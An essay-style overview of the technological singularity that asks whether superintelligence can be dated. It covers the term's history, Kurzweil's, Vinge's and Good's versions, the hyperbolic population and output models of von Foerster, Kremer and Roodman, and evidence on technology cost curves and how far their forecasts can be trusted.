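# The technological singularity: can the arrival of superintelligence be dated, and is its path fixed?

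## What is the singularity, and what does it mean to say that its path is fixed?

The technological singularity is the break in human history that some writers expect when machines become far more intelligent than people. Mathematicians and science-fiction authors developed the idea in the second half of the twentieth century. They reasoned that intelligence produces technology, so a sufficiently intelligent machine could build a better machine, which could build a better one still. Some people who expect the singularity also believe that it will come along a set path, at a date anyone can estimate by extending past progress, but one can expect it without believing this.

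Writers on the singularity share a few terms but use them inconsistently. Human-level AI can do nearly any intellectual task about as well as a capable person. A superintelligence far exceeds the best humans in nearly every kind of intellectual work, so a chess program does not qualify, however strong it is. A machine might surpass humans by thinking faster or by thinking in a better way. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge distinguished the two in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). He used "weak superhumanity" for a human-like mind that runs very fast, and doubted that a dog's mind would ever reach human insight merely by running faster.

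Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is the process in which AI does part or all of the work of building its successors. An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in AI capability caused by AI systems building better AI systems. RSI can happen without an explosion. For example, AI could keep building its successors while each generation brings a smaller improvement than the last, so progress slows down. Superintelligence could also arrive without RSI, if human researchers developed it themselves.

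Takeoff is the period between roughly human-level AI and superintelligence, and takeoff speed refers to how long that period lasts. A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level. Timelines and takeoff speed are separate questions, though people often confuse them. Someone can expect human-level AI in fifty years and superintelligence a week later, or human-level AI next year and superintelligence a generation after that.

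### Where the word comes from

The word "singularity" entered the subject through *John von Neumann*, Ulam's (1958) obituary of his friend, a leading mathematician of the century. Ulam recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be "approaching some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which life could not go on in its familiar form. This is Ulam's summary of the conversation, but later writers often print it as von Neumann's own words. The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil, for example, attributed it to von Neumann in quotation marks in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001). Ulam's summary is about technology in general and doesn't mention thinking machines.

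Vinge connected the idea to machines. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction, in its entry *Singularity*, quotes his recollection that he first used the phrase "technological singularity" on a scientific panel in 1982. In January 1983 he wrote in *Omni* magazine that the coming transition would be as hard to see into as the centre of a black hole. The best-known version of the idea is in his 1993 essay for a NASA symposium, where he also distinguished his meaning from von Neumann's. He thought that faster progress alone would bring a glut of technical riches, but that a singularity required the creation of minds greater than human ones.

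Part of the later confusion arises because "singularity" has two scientific meanings. In mathematics, it is a point where a function breaks down, usually because its value goes to infinity. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) derives the name of the technological singularity from this sense, though the more exact term for a curve that goes to infinity at a finite date is a vertical asymptote. In physics, the term emphasizes what we cannot know. The Long Now Foundation quotes Stephen Hawking as saying that at the centre of a black hole, the laws of science and "our ability to predict the future would break down". Readers who think of the mathematical meaning therefore expect a date, while those who think of a black hole expect to be unable to foresee what happens.

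### Three meanings

By 2007 the word "singularity" covered at least three ideas. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, distinguished them in a post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007) and described a modest core claim and a stronger one for each.

One meaning of the singularity is a feedback loop in which machines design better machines, an idea from the British statistician I. J. Good. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) imagined engineers building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then of a baby, then of a baby Newton. They educate the last machine, teach it how it is made and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. Science would then develop explosively, by which he meant far faster than ever before. Three years later, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*,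 Good (1965) called this an "intelligence explosion". In the strong version that Yudkowsky describes, the loop behaves like a nuclear chain reaction, with each improvement setting off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size until the process reaches physical limits. The loop doesn't imply a date, though Good guessed 1978, "for what it is worth".

Vinge uses "singularity" to mean a point beyond which prediction fails. Every forecast about society assumes that humans are the most intelligent actors in it, and that assumption is false once something more intelligent exists. Yudkowsky illustrates the strong version of this idea with Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat the world champion in 1997. To predict its moves, a spectator would have had to play as well as it did. The example also shows a limit of the idea, since a spectator who could not predict a single move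 might still have predicted the winner.

The third meaning is steadily accelerating change, and its best-known advocate is Kurzweil. On this view, advances in technology speed up further advances, so technology improves along smooth, typically exponential curves. In the strong version, people can use those curves to predict fairly precisely when AI will arrive. For Kurzweil, the singularity is change so fast and deep that it ruptures human history. His later essay *Reinventing humanity* describes it as a period in which people merge with their machines, rather than a single moment.

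The modest versions of these claims are reasonably compatible, but the strong versions contradict each other, as Yudkowsky pointed out. Suppose a forecaster extends Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, to the year 2099. If smarter-than-human machines arrive before then, the forecaster is predicting the actions of minds that Vinge thought nobody could predict. The forecast also ignores the feedback loop, since machines that think much faster than people should push progress above the old curve.

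Vinge did give dates, writing that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence came before 2005 or after 2030. He extrapolated from the record of computer hardware built by human engineers, and he considered only what came after the singularity unforeseeable. Even so, his window was twenty-five years wide, and he expected the event to come as a surprise, perhaps even to the researchers who set it off. Narrowing the window is also difficult because forecasts may become less reliable before superintelligence arrives. Once AI does much of the research, which can happen years earlier, the record of human-led progress becomes a weaker guide. Kurzweil replies that people can think abstractly enough to say meaningful things about life after the singularity. This may well hold for broad outlines, but it does little to support a precise date.

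People still mix these meanings. *Welcome to the singularity* (Kahn, 2026) collects statements from Elon Musk, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and the founders of the payments company Stripe that the singularity has already begun. The Stripe founders conceded that the term was "fuzzy and perhaps overworked". Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, told a meeting of the International Monetary Fund the same thing in October 2026. The lecture text in *Import AI 477* (Clark, 2026) explains the word as AI that speeds up science until people find it hard to keep pace. That could happen well before any machine is superintelligent, so Clark was not claiming that superintelligence has arrived.

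### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

Whether past progress points to a date depends partly on what kind of growth it is. Exponential growth has a constant doubling time, while the doubling time of hyperbolic growth shrinks so fast that the formula reaches infinity at a finite date. For example, an exponential quantity that starts at 1 might double every two years. A hyperbolic quantity that starts at 1 might take four years to double, then two, then one, with each doubling taking half as long as the last.

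| Doublings | Size | Time needed, exponential | Time needed, hyperbolic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2 | 2 years | 4 years |
| 2 | 4 | 4 years | 6 years |
| 3 | 8 | 6 years | 7 years |
| 4 | 16 | 8 years | 7.5 years |
| 5 | 32 | 10 years | 7.75 years |
| 10 | 1,024 | 20 years | about 3 days short of 8 years |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 40 years | about 4 minutes short of 8 years |

The doubling times of the hyperbolic quantity (4 + 2 + 1 + ½ + …) add up to 8 years, so its curve has a vertical asymptote at year 8. With t as the time in years, the hyperbolic quantity is 8/(8 − t) and the exponential one is 2^(t/2). The exponential quantity grows at a rate proportional to its size, while the hyperbolic one grows at a rate proportional to the square of its size, so it grows four times as fast when it is twice as large. The hyperbolic quantity is still the smaller of the two for the first seven years.

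No real quantity becomes infinite, so if a formula that fits past data has a vertical asymptote at some date, the formula must fail by then. It fails because something it leaves out, such as energy or the time an experiment takes, starts to matter.

The two kinds of growth also yield dates in different ways. A hyperbolic curve implies a date, the time at which it goes to infinity. An exponential curve has no special point, and the sharp bend that people see on a chart moves when they rescale the axes. To get a date from one, a forecaster has to choose a threshold, such as the computing power of a human brain, and argue that something happens when machines cross it. Kurzweil's singularity is of this exponential kind. He describes a "nearly vertical" phase of growth but says that the rates stay finite and that no mathematical break occurs. He also thinks that the rate of exponential growth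 itself grows exponentially, which shortens the doubling time, but too slowly to produce an asymptote.

### Four claims about the path

To say that the path to superintelligence is fixed is to make up to four claims at once:

1. Superintelligence will come.
2. It will come along a lawful curve, whose shape people can read off past progress.
3. People can know its date in advance.
4. No human choice can alter whether or when it comes.

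A solar eclipse meets all four conditions. It will happen, it follows from the laws of motion, astronomers can predict its date centuries ahead, and nobody can prevent it. A United States presidential election will also happen, barring catastrophe, and people know the date years in advance. But Congress set that date and could change it. So people can know the date of an event even when no law of nature determines it and humans could change it.

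Other examples separate the remaining claims. A large earthquake on an active fault is certain to come eventually and nobody can stop it, but seismologists cannot say when. A child's height follows a regular curve but never reaches three metres. Astronomers may know the day on which an asteroid will pass close to Earth before they know whether it will hit. Money in a savings account at a fixed rate grows along an exact curve, but the owner can stop the growth at any time by emptying the account. AI is probably most like the savings account, because its progress depends on people who keep paying for chips and research. A steady curve of AI progress may therefore show only that this spending has continued.

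The claims about the curve and about choice together make up the fixed-path assumption, which is that progress follows a set course whose shape and timing do not depend on what people decide. This assumption is a special case of technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and that society adapts to it.

Authors combine the claims differently. *Machines of Loving Grace* reports that Kurzweil takes an exponential trend as proof that the singularity is inevitable, and that he dates it to 2045. Vinge argued from competition instead. He held that if the singularity can happen it will, even if every government feared it, because any country that forbade the next advance would hand it to a rival. He was less sure that it can happen. If single neurons compute far more than most researchers believed, he wrote, hardware progress might level off and no machine would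 ever wake up. His list of writings, *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, includes a 2007 talk called "What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen?" He also thought people had some influence over how the singularity happens, because they set the initial conditions, as a small push sets off an avalanche.

The question is pressing in December 2026 because AI does a growing share of the research that produces new AI. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, and Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes AI systems that have begun to automate more of their own development. It is less clear how much this speeds up progress. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), who work at METR, an organisation that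 tests AI systems, find in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the relevant abilities are improving quickly and getting harder to measure. METR also examined Anthropic from the inside, but the company redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Both companies treat the pace as something people can change. OpenAI states that its staff still decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system. On December 4 Anthropic's chief science officer took up a proposal from his counterpart at OpenAI. Under the proposal, as Kaplan (2026) describes it in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, laboratories would adopt common limits on their models and hold back at each one until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough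 to go on.

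## Does the long history of population and output point to a date?

The best-known date derived from a hyperbolic curve, Friday, 13 November 2026, has now passed. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, published in *Science*, fitted the curve to two thousand years of world population and found that it went to infinity on that day.

The three worked in a department of electrical engineering, and their idea was about communication. In most animal populations crowding slows growth, because individuals compete for food and space. People can talk to one another and cooperate, so a larger human population might be better at overcoming the hazards of nature and might therefore grow faster. If the growth rate rises in proportion to the population, the result is a hyperbolic curve. The authors collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and looked for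 the curve of this kind that came closest to them:

N = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

In the equation, N is the number of people and t is the year. Each doubling takes about half the time left before November 13, 2026, so a doubling that began in 1960 would take 34 years. Shendruk (2026) notes in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* that the doubling time would have fallen to about five years by 2016 and six months by the end of 2025.

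The curve typically missed the estimates by only 7%. The exact day was a joke. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen, quoted in Gibbs (2026), *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, explains that 13 November was von Foerster's birthday and that his paper gives an error of five and a half years either way. The table compares the formula with actual population, using figures up to 1980 from a study by the economist Michael Kremer, discussed below.

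| Year | Population, formula (billions) | Population, actual (billions) | Yearly growth, formula | Yearly growth, actual |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1800 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.4% | 0.6% |
| 1900 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 1.5% | 2.0% |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.5 | 2.1% | 1.8% |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 | 3.7% | 1.3% |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.8 | 14.4% | 1.0% |

The growth rate fell below the formula's prediction long before the population did. It peaked at 2.1% in 1968, as Roodman (2020) reports in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, and fell below the formula's rate during the 1970s. Yet Willms reports in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that the population was still larger than the formula predicted in 1994. For about 25 years after growth began to slow, anyone looking only at the population would have thought the formula was working.

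### Why the curve fitted, and why it stopped

Von Foerster and his colleagues had a curve and a rough idea of its cause. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, supplied an economic theory. An invention costs the same to make however many people use it, so if each person has the same chance of inventing something, a population twice as large produces twice as many ideas for everyone to share. Better technology then feeds more people. Kremer assumed that for most of history population rose until income per person was back at subsistence. The two steps are:

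- growth rate of technology = g × p
- growth rate of population = (growth rate of technology) / (1 − α)

Here p is the population, g is how inventive each person is, and α measures how much output rises when more people work the same land. With α at two thirds, technology that is 1% better supports about 3% more people. Together, the two steps make the growth rate of population proportional to its size, which gives von Foerster's curve. Kremer checked this against population estimates going back a million years and found that each extra billion people was associated with annual growth about half a percentage point higher.

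The same theory explains the failure. In Kremer's fuller model, technology can improve faster and faster, but there is a limit to how fast people can have children. Once technology outpaces births, income per person starts to rise. Extra income leads poor people to have more surviving children but rich people to have fewer, partly because education and better wages make parents' time more valuable. Accelerating technology therefore eventually slows population growth by making people richer. People still produce ideas, and ideas still produce resources, but extra resources no longer produce extra people.

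Von Foerster and his colleagues also thought the curve could be changed. They proposed a "peoplo-stat", which would hold the population constant by cutting the average family to just above two children. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, takes this as a sign that von Foerster never believed in the date. In Kremer's explanation, population growth slows without such a device because richer parents choose to have smaller families. *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (2025) confirms that population followed a hyperbola in the past, and predicts that it will peak and then decline.

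### Five regions cut off by the sea

Population and technology would rise together whichever caused the other, so Kremer looked for places that had developed separately. When the ice sheets melted, around 10,000 BC, the sea flooded the land bridges between the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island, a small island near Tasmania. If more people produce more ideas, the larger regions, which presumably started with more people, should have had more advanced technology by around 1500, when Europeans renewed contact.

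| Region | Land (million km²) | People per km², about 1500 | People per km², Kremer's model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 | 4.85 (set to match) |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 0.018 to 0.074 | 0.031 |

The level of technology followed the same order as the land area. The Americas had cities and elaborate calendars, while mainland Australia had hunters and gatherers with boomerangs and polished stone tools. The Tasmanians had neither of these tools and had lost the ability to make bone tools. On Flinders Island, which covers 680 square kilometres, the last inhabitants died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off. Kremer calculated that if population had no effect on technology, the four regions that stayed inhabited would fall into this order by chance one time in 24, and all five one time in 120.

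This is good evidence that population size matters, though it comes from a single ranking of very few places. Larger landmasses also have more climates and more species worth domesticating, which could produce the same order. The model predicts ranks better than amounts, since the Americas held about six times as many people as it predicts. The test also concerns the cause of the acceleration, so it would give the same result whether the curve's asymptote was in 2026 or 2500.

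### Later dates

Johansen and Sornette (2001), in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, studied economic output and share prices as well as population. They found that the data could hardly settle the date, because curves with quite different dates fit almost equally well. A date of 2050 fit the recent centuries better than 2030 did, but the early ones worse. When they left the date free, a simple curve gave 2078 for population and 2067 and 2068 for two American share indices. They arrived at 2052, plus or minus ten years, using a more elaborate curve with oscillations that speed up as the date approaches. They expected a change of regime around then, not an infinite population. Because population growth had already peaked, they thought the change might have begun.

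David Roodman, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, built the most careful model of this kind. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, used gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. He considers it a better guide than population to how much people can innovate, and its growth has slowed less. His figures run from $1.6 billion in 10,000 BC, which is four million people at $400 each, to about $74 trillion in 2019, all in 1990 prices. In simplified form, his equation is:

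growth rate = s × Y^B + δ + random shocks

Y is output, s is a constant and δ covers steady losses such as depreciation. If B is zero, growth is exponential. If B is above zero, growth speeds up as output rises, and once output is large enough, the curve approaches a vertical asymptote. Roodman estimated B at 0.55, so doubling output raises the first term by nearly half.

The shocks stand for events such as the Black Death, and their effects last because a plague that delays one invention also delays whatever people would have built on it. Simulated histories that start in 10,000 BC therefore differ enormously. Output goes to infinity by 3000 BC in one of them, but has not done so by AD 5000 in others. When Roodman started the simulations from actual output in 2019, almost all of them reached infinite output, in a median year of 2047, with a 95% confidence range of 16 years either way. He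 had hoped that randomness would make infinite output only a possibility.

That range takes for granted that the equation is the right one. The date also moves when Roodman changes the data:

| Data | Median year |
| --- | --- |
| World output since 10,000 BC (preferred) | 2047 |
| The same, with the older estimates scaled down or up | 2050 or 2043 |
| World output since 1 million BC, with yearly figures after 1950 | 2060 |
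| The same, with one figure per decade after 1950 | 2041 |
| World output since 10,000 BC, stopping in 2000 | 2031 |
| The same, from a different set of estimates | 2022 |
| World population since 10,000 BC | 2175 |

With output per person in place of total output, the median year fell before 6600 BC.

Someone who applied Roodman's method to the series ending in 2000 would have expected the asymptote in 2031, 31 years ahead. By 2019 the method gave 2047, still 28 years ahead. The predicted date became 16 years later in 19 years because output grew more slowly than the equation required. Roodman himself acknowledges that output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was far higher than his model would have predicted from earlier history, and that since 1990 it has been lower.

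### How good is the ancient evidence?

Nobody counted the world's population in 5000 BC, so figures for that period are estimates. Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, traced Kremer's estimates for 10,000 BC to 400 BC back to one speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. Roodman's series has a similar problem, because its ancient output figures are mostly population estimates multiplied by a subsistence income. Garfinkel also examined newer archaeological data and found that most of them did not clearly show hyperbolic growth. He accepts that growth sped up in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, but argues that a single jump from slow to fast growth explains the evidence at least as well as a smooth acceleration over ten thousand years.

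Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, agreed in the comments that the figures for AD 1 to 1500 are too poor to show acceleration. An error of 50% in the population of AD 1 would be enough to change the result. He still preferred the smooth curve. He thought a model with three separate periods of exponential growth fitted very badly after 1500, the one period with reliable data, even though it has more numbers to adjust and so ought to fit better than a simple curve.

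In the discussion of *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Roodman noted that Garfinkel had mainly tested whether the growth rate rises in exact proportion to the size of the economy. In Roodman's equation, that means a B of 1, but any B above zero leads to an asymptote. Roodman found it quite plausible that growth speeds up in separate episodes, and that these are all in the past. But if each jump is much larger than the last and comes sooner, a series of jumps can also run to infinity. In one model of this type, the economy doubles every few days or weeks after the next jump.

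Growth has accelerated on either view, since it is far faster today than any plausible figure for the Middle Ages. The record is weaker evidence for a date. If Garfinkel is right, it consists of perhaps two jumps, the arrival of farming and of industry, which are too few to show when to expect a third. If Christiano is right, a smooth curve describes the record better, but much of the pre-1500 data behind that curve is guesswork.

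### Could AI repair the broken link?

The loop broke because wealth stopped producing more people. Alexander (2019) suggests in *1960* that AI could repair it by turning money into researchers. Roodman describes an imaginary economy that shows why this would matter. It starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Over a generation it invests enough to double all four. Twice the labour, capital and skills, used with technology that is twice as good, yield four times the output. The economy can now invest four times as much, so each input rises from two units to six, and output grows ninefold, to 36.

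In this example, output buys more of everything, including labour. Standard growth theory since the 1950s has avoided such runaway growth by assuming that output does not affect how fast labour and technology grow. That assumption is reasonable for labour in a country where richer parents have fewer children, but it would be a poor one if a company could buy more computers and run more AI researchers on them. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows that even equations that rule out a vertical asymptote for a human workforce of constant size can produce one when AI supplies the labour.

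This is a serious reason to think that growth could accelerate again, provided AI can do most of what human researchers do. But it makes the old dates less relevant. The historical loop ran only as fast as people raised children, while the new one would depend on how fast companies can build chip factories and train better models, and on when AI becomes good enough to close the loop. Estimates of the population in 5000 BC don't help predict any of this. The new loop could send output past any level on Roodman's curve well before 2047, or it could start long after.

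### What a good fit says about a date

A good fit over thousands of years is evidence against the idea that steady growth is the natural state of the economy. Roodman draws roughly this conclusion. He doesn't expect infinite output, but he thinks a system that grows faster as it gets larger is unstable, and that the range of possible futures is wide and includes collapse. When he added natural resources that the economy uses up, simulated output accelerated as before and then plunged to zero. Someone living through the acceleration could not have told from the output curve alone whether collapse was coming.

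Von Foerster and his colleagues thought they had evidence that the date was reliable. They calculated that Charlemagne, using the population figures available in his time, could have predicted it to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. They put their own error at about 10 years. This convergence is weaker evidence of a natural law than it looks, because the time left was also shrinking, from about 1,200 years under Charlemagne to 67 in 1960. As a share of the time left, the error fell only from about a quarter to about a seventh. In *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) prove that in one random version of hyperbolic growth, the uncertainty stays in proportion to the time left, even for a forecaster who knows every constant in the equation. Von Foerster and his colleagues also did not know whether their equation would continue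 to hold. In nearly all of their data, more resources had meant more people, so the fit could not show that this would change, and population growth peaked eight years after they published.

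## Do technologies improve along fixed curves?

Computing is far better documented than the ancient economy, since historians know what many old machines cost and how fast they ran. The amount of calculation a dollar buys has grown for more than a century. Kurzweil bases his forecast on that record and on the idea that each advance in technology speeds up the next, which he calls the law of accelerating returns. He introduced it in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) and developed it in the 2001 essay of that name and in two later books, *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) and *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024).

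In the 2001 essay, Kurzweil took 49 well-known calculators and computers from the twentieth century and worked out how much computing speed each offered per $1,000, adjusted for inflation. He plotted the results on a chart where steady exponential growth makes a straight line, but his points curved upwards. Computing power per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he wrote.

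Moore's law covers only the last part of this chart. Kurzweil argues that any single technology follows an S-curve, improving slowly, then quickly, then slowly again as it nears its limits, and that growth continues because a new technology takes over. Computing has moved from electromechanical calculators to relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. He expected transistors to stop shrinking by 2019 and three-dimensional chips to come next.

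The acceleration in computing was real. Farmer and Lafond (2015) note in *How predictable is technological progress?* that other long-term studies also found computers improving faster than exponentially. But four handovers are a small sample, and they come from a technology that did find successors. Airliners got much faster until the 1960s, and most have cruised at about the same speed since.

### Where the acceleration comes from

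Kurzweil also gives a simple model of why computing speeds up. It has two steps:

- computing power per dollar = a × knowledge of how to build computers
- yearly gain in knowledge = b × spending on computing × computing power per dollar

Here a and b are constants. Together, the steps make the growth rate of knowledge proportional to spending. If spending stays level, computing power grows exponentially. If spending doubles, the doubling time halves. Kurzweil assumes that spending grows exponentially, so the doubling time keeps shrinking. The acceleration in his model therefore depends on people choosing to spend more each year.

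Later figures allow a rough test of the formula that Kurzweil fitted to the twentieth-century machines. The formula implies that computing power per dollar would grow about 475,000-fold between 2005 and 2024. Honigmann, who reviewed Kurzweil's 2024 book for *The Spectator*, writes that a dollar bought around 12 million computations per second in 2005 and about 48 billion by the time of the review. That is a 4,000-fold gain, or one doubling about every 19 months. Differences in what the two sources count may explain part of the gap. Still, Honigmann's figures fit exponential growth with a constant doubling time much better than a doubling time that had already fallen to a year and was still shrinking.

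Kurzweil made a similar forecast in 2008, in The Christian Science Monitor's *Expect exponential progress*. He wrote that computing per dollar had improved a billionfold in four decades and would do so again in the next 25 years. This would require the average doubling time to fall from 16 months to 10.

### How Kurzweil gets 2029 and 2045

Kurzweil's first threshold is the computing power of a human brain. He estimates that the brain has 100 billion neurons with 1,000 connections each, and that each connection performs 200 calculations a second, for a total of 2 × 10^16 calculations a second. In 2001 he expected $1,000 to buy that much computing power around 2023, and enough to match all human brains combined around 2049.

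He isn't worried that his estimate of the brain's computing power may be wrong, because on his curve a brain that computes 100 times as much would delay the date by only about six years. Fast exponential growth does make a forecast less sensitive to such errors, but the length of the delay depends on the growth rate. At one doubling every 19 months, the same error would delay the date by more than ten years.

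Kurzweil acknowledges that hardware alone does not make a machine intelligent. He expected the software to come mainly from copying the brain's design, and he thought that scanners would improve exponentially too, with robots the size of blood cells scanning the brain from inside by 2030. His date of 2029 for an AI that can do everything a human can therefore combines a hardware trend with a judgement about software. The leading AI systems of 2026 learn from huge amounts of text and then from trial and error on tasks, not from brain scans, so even if 2029 turns out to be right, part of his reasoning was wrong.

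He uses a larger threshold for 2045. In *The Singularity Is Near* he calculates that by the mid-2040s $1,000 will buy 10^26 calculations a second, roughly the capacity of all human brains by his estimate at the time. If the world spends a trillion dollars a year on such machines, each year's production will have a billion times that capacity. He chose this point as the singularity, but with one doubling a year, a threshold of a million times would have put the date ten years earlier.

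Kurzweil also defines the singularity loosely, as a period of very rapid change. *Review of Kurzweil The Singularity Is Near* calls this vaguer than the older idea of the singularity as the arrival of superintelligence. A forecaster could hardly say in which year such a period began, even afterwards.

It also covers much more than computers. In *Singularity draft review (crossposted at CT)* (2005), the economist John Quiggin describes the book's claim as acceleration in computing, biotechnology and nanotechnology that almost instantly changes what it means to be human. He saw little need to change his review when he reposted it in *Singularity review repost* (2012). A curve for computing is not enough to support a claim this broad, because cheaper calculation does not by itself shorten a drug trial. Kurzweil does have evidence from other fields. When the Human Genome Project began, critics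 calculated that it would take thousands of years at the sequencing speed of the time, but it finished slightly ahead of its fifteen-year schedule.

### Who chooses the milestones?

Kurzweil extends the law back to the beginning of life. A chart in the 2005 book lists milestones from the first cells to the personal computer, and the gaps between them keep shrinking. The physicist Theodore Modis objected that such milestones are hand-picked. People know recent history in more detail, so they may list the telephone and the computer separately but give the whole evolution of fish a single entry, which makes change appear to accelerate whether or not it did.

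Kurzweil replied with fifteen lists from different sources, including the Encyclopaedia Britannica and the American Museum of Natural History, which all gave roughly the same line. This is a good answer to the charge that he picked events to suit his theory, but a weaker one to the problem of hindsight, because everyone who compiles such a list lives at the recent end of it. Modis had collected thirteen such lists himself in 2002, fitted an S-curve to them, and concluded that the rate of change had already peaked and would fall.

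### Moore's law and Wright's law

Prices are a better test than milestones because nobody has to judge which events were important. In the general form that researchers test, Moore's law holds that the cost of a technology falls by a constant percentage each year. Wright's law holds that cost falls by a constant percentage each time total production to date doubles. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) traces Wright's law to Theodore Wright's 1936 study of aeroplane costs. Wright found that labour costs fell as workers gained experience and got better tools. He considered only better ways of making the same design, not new designs.

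Suppose a battery gets 20% cheaper whenever total production doubles, and total production doubles every two years. The price then falls by 20% every two years, which fits both Moore's law and Wright's law. But if every battery factory closed, Moore's law would still predict a lower price two years later, while Wright's would predict no change. If a government bought more batteries, the price would fall sooner under Wright's law but not under Moore's. The fixed-path assumption needs something like Moore's law, in which progress depends only on time.

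Nagy and colleagues (2013) compared the two laws on 62 technologies and concluded, as quoted in *Technological Parasitism* (2019), that Wright's law forecast best, with Moore's law close behind. Lafond and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, also found only a slight advantage for Wright's law. When one law missed badly, the other usually missed in the same direction by a similar amount. One would expect this if production grew steadily in most of the data, as in the battery example. The good record of Moore's law therefore does not show that costs would have fallen on schedule however much people had produced.

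Technologies also improve at very different speeds. The price of a watt of solar capacity fell about 2,330-fold between 1956 and 2013, while nuclear electricity became two or three times as expensive and the price of coal showed no long-term trend in 150 years. Farmer and Lafond began with cost records for 66 technologies and dropped 13 that had not clearly improved. The table gives some of their estimates, converted to percentages.

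| Technology | Typical yearly change in cost | Time for cost to halve |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DNA sequencing | −57% | 10 months |
| Hard disks | −44% | 14 months |
| Transistors | −39% | 17 months |
| Cars (US) | −8% | 9 years |
| Aluminium | −2% | about 35 years |
| Crude oil | +1% | no clear improvement |
| Nuclear electricity | +14% | no improvement |

Computing and DNA sequencing, which Kurzweil uses as examples, are among the fastest-improving technologies in the table. Most of the others improve steadily but slowly, and the table gives no evidence that every technology is approaching a vertical phase.

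### One forecast and its error band

Farmer and Lafond's main result concerns how far anyone can trust such trends. Suppose that a factory fire keeps a cost from falling as much as usual this year. If the technology followed a fixed curve, the cost would return to the curve once the trouble was over. Farmer and Lafond treat cost as a random walk with drift instead. Each year it changes by a typical amount plus a random shock, and the next year's change starts from wherever the cost has ended up:

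log cost this year = log cost last year + μ + shock

Here μ is the drift, the typical yearly change, and K is the typical size of the shocks. Shocks add up in this model, and lost time is not made up later. The model's forecasts were better on average than those from a fixed trend line, especially over short periods. So these technologies improved at a typical rate, but they did not return to a fixed schedule after a delay.

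For a forecast τ years ahead from m past yearly changes, the typical error is about:

K × √(τ + τ²/m)

The first term under the root comes from future shocks. The second comes from not knowing the true drift, and grows faster because an error in the yearly rate compounds.

For transistors, Farmer and Lafond have 38 years of data, so m is 37. The drift is −0.50 and K is 0.24, both in natural logarithms. The central forecast for ten years ahead is a total change of −5, so a transistor should cost about 1/148 as much. The typical error is 0.24 × √(10 + 100/37), or about 0.86. A 95% range extends about twice that far each way, which means dividing or multiplying 148 by nearly 6.

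| Years ahead | Central forecast: cost falls by a factor of | 95% range |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.6 | 1.0 to 2.7 |
| 5 | 12 | 4 to 39 |
| 10 | 148 | 26 to 840 |
| 20 | 22,000 | 1,500 to 330,000 |

Cost will almost certainly keep falling, but the date at which it will reach any particular level is uncertain. On the central forecast, cost falls a thousandfold in about 14 years, while the edges of the 95% range reach that level after about 10 and 19 years. This range is for one of the most regular technologies on record, and it leaves out the tendency of good years to follow good years. Including that tendency widens the range for the ten-year fall in cost to between a factor of 20 and a factor of 1,100.

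Farmer and Lafond tested the method by making 6,391 forecasts from past dates, each based on the five most recent yearly changes in cost. The forecasts looked up to 20 years ahead, and their errors grew with the length of the forecast much as the theory predicted. Trends sometimes broke, but not often or badly enough to make the forecasts useless. This is strong evidence that technological progress has some regularity. However, the evidence comes from products that people could already make, unlike superintelligence, which nobody has built.

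They also found that technologies that improve faster tend to have larger shocks. DNA sequencing, the fastest-improving technology in the table, had a K of 0.83, more than three times that of transistors. If the same relationship holds for AI, its rapid progress makes the date of superintelligence harder to predict.

### A smooth curve can hide rising effort

Moore's law looks smooth partly because the chart leaves out the cost of keeping it going. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, found that doubling the density of chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. They estimated the number of researchers by dividing research spending by the wages of skilled workers. Some of that spending probably bought improvements other than density, so the factor is approximate. They describe progress with a simple product:

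growth rate = number of researchers × research productivity

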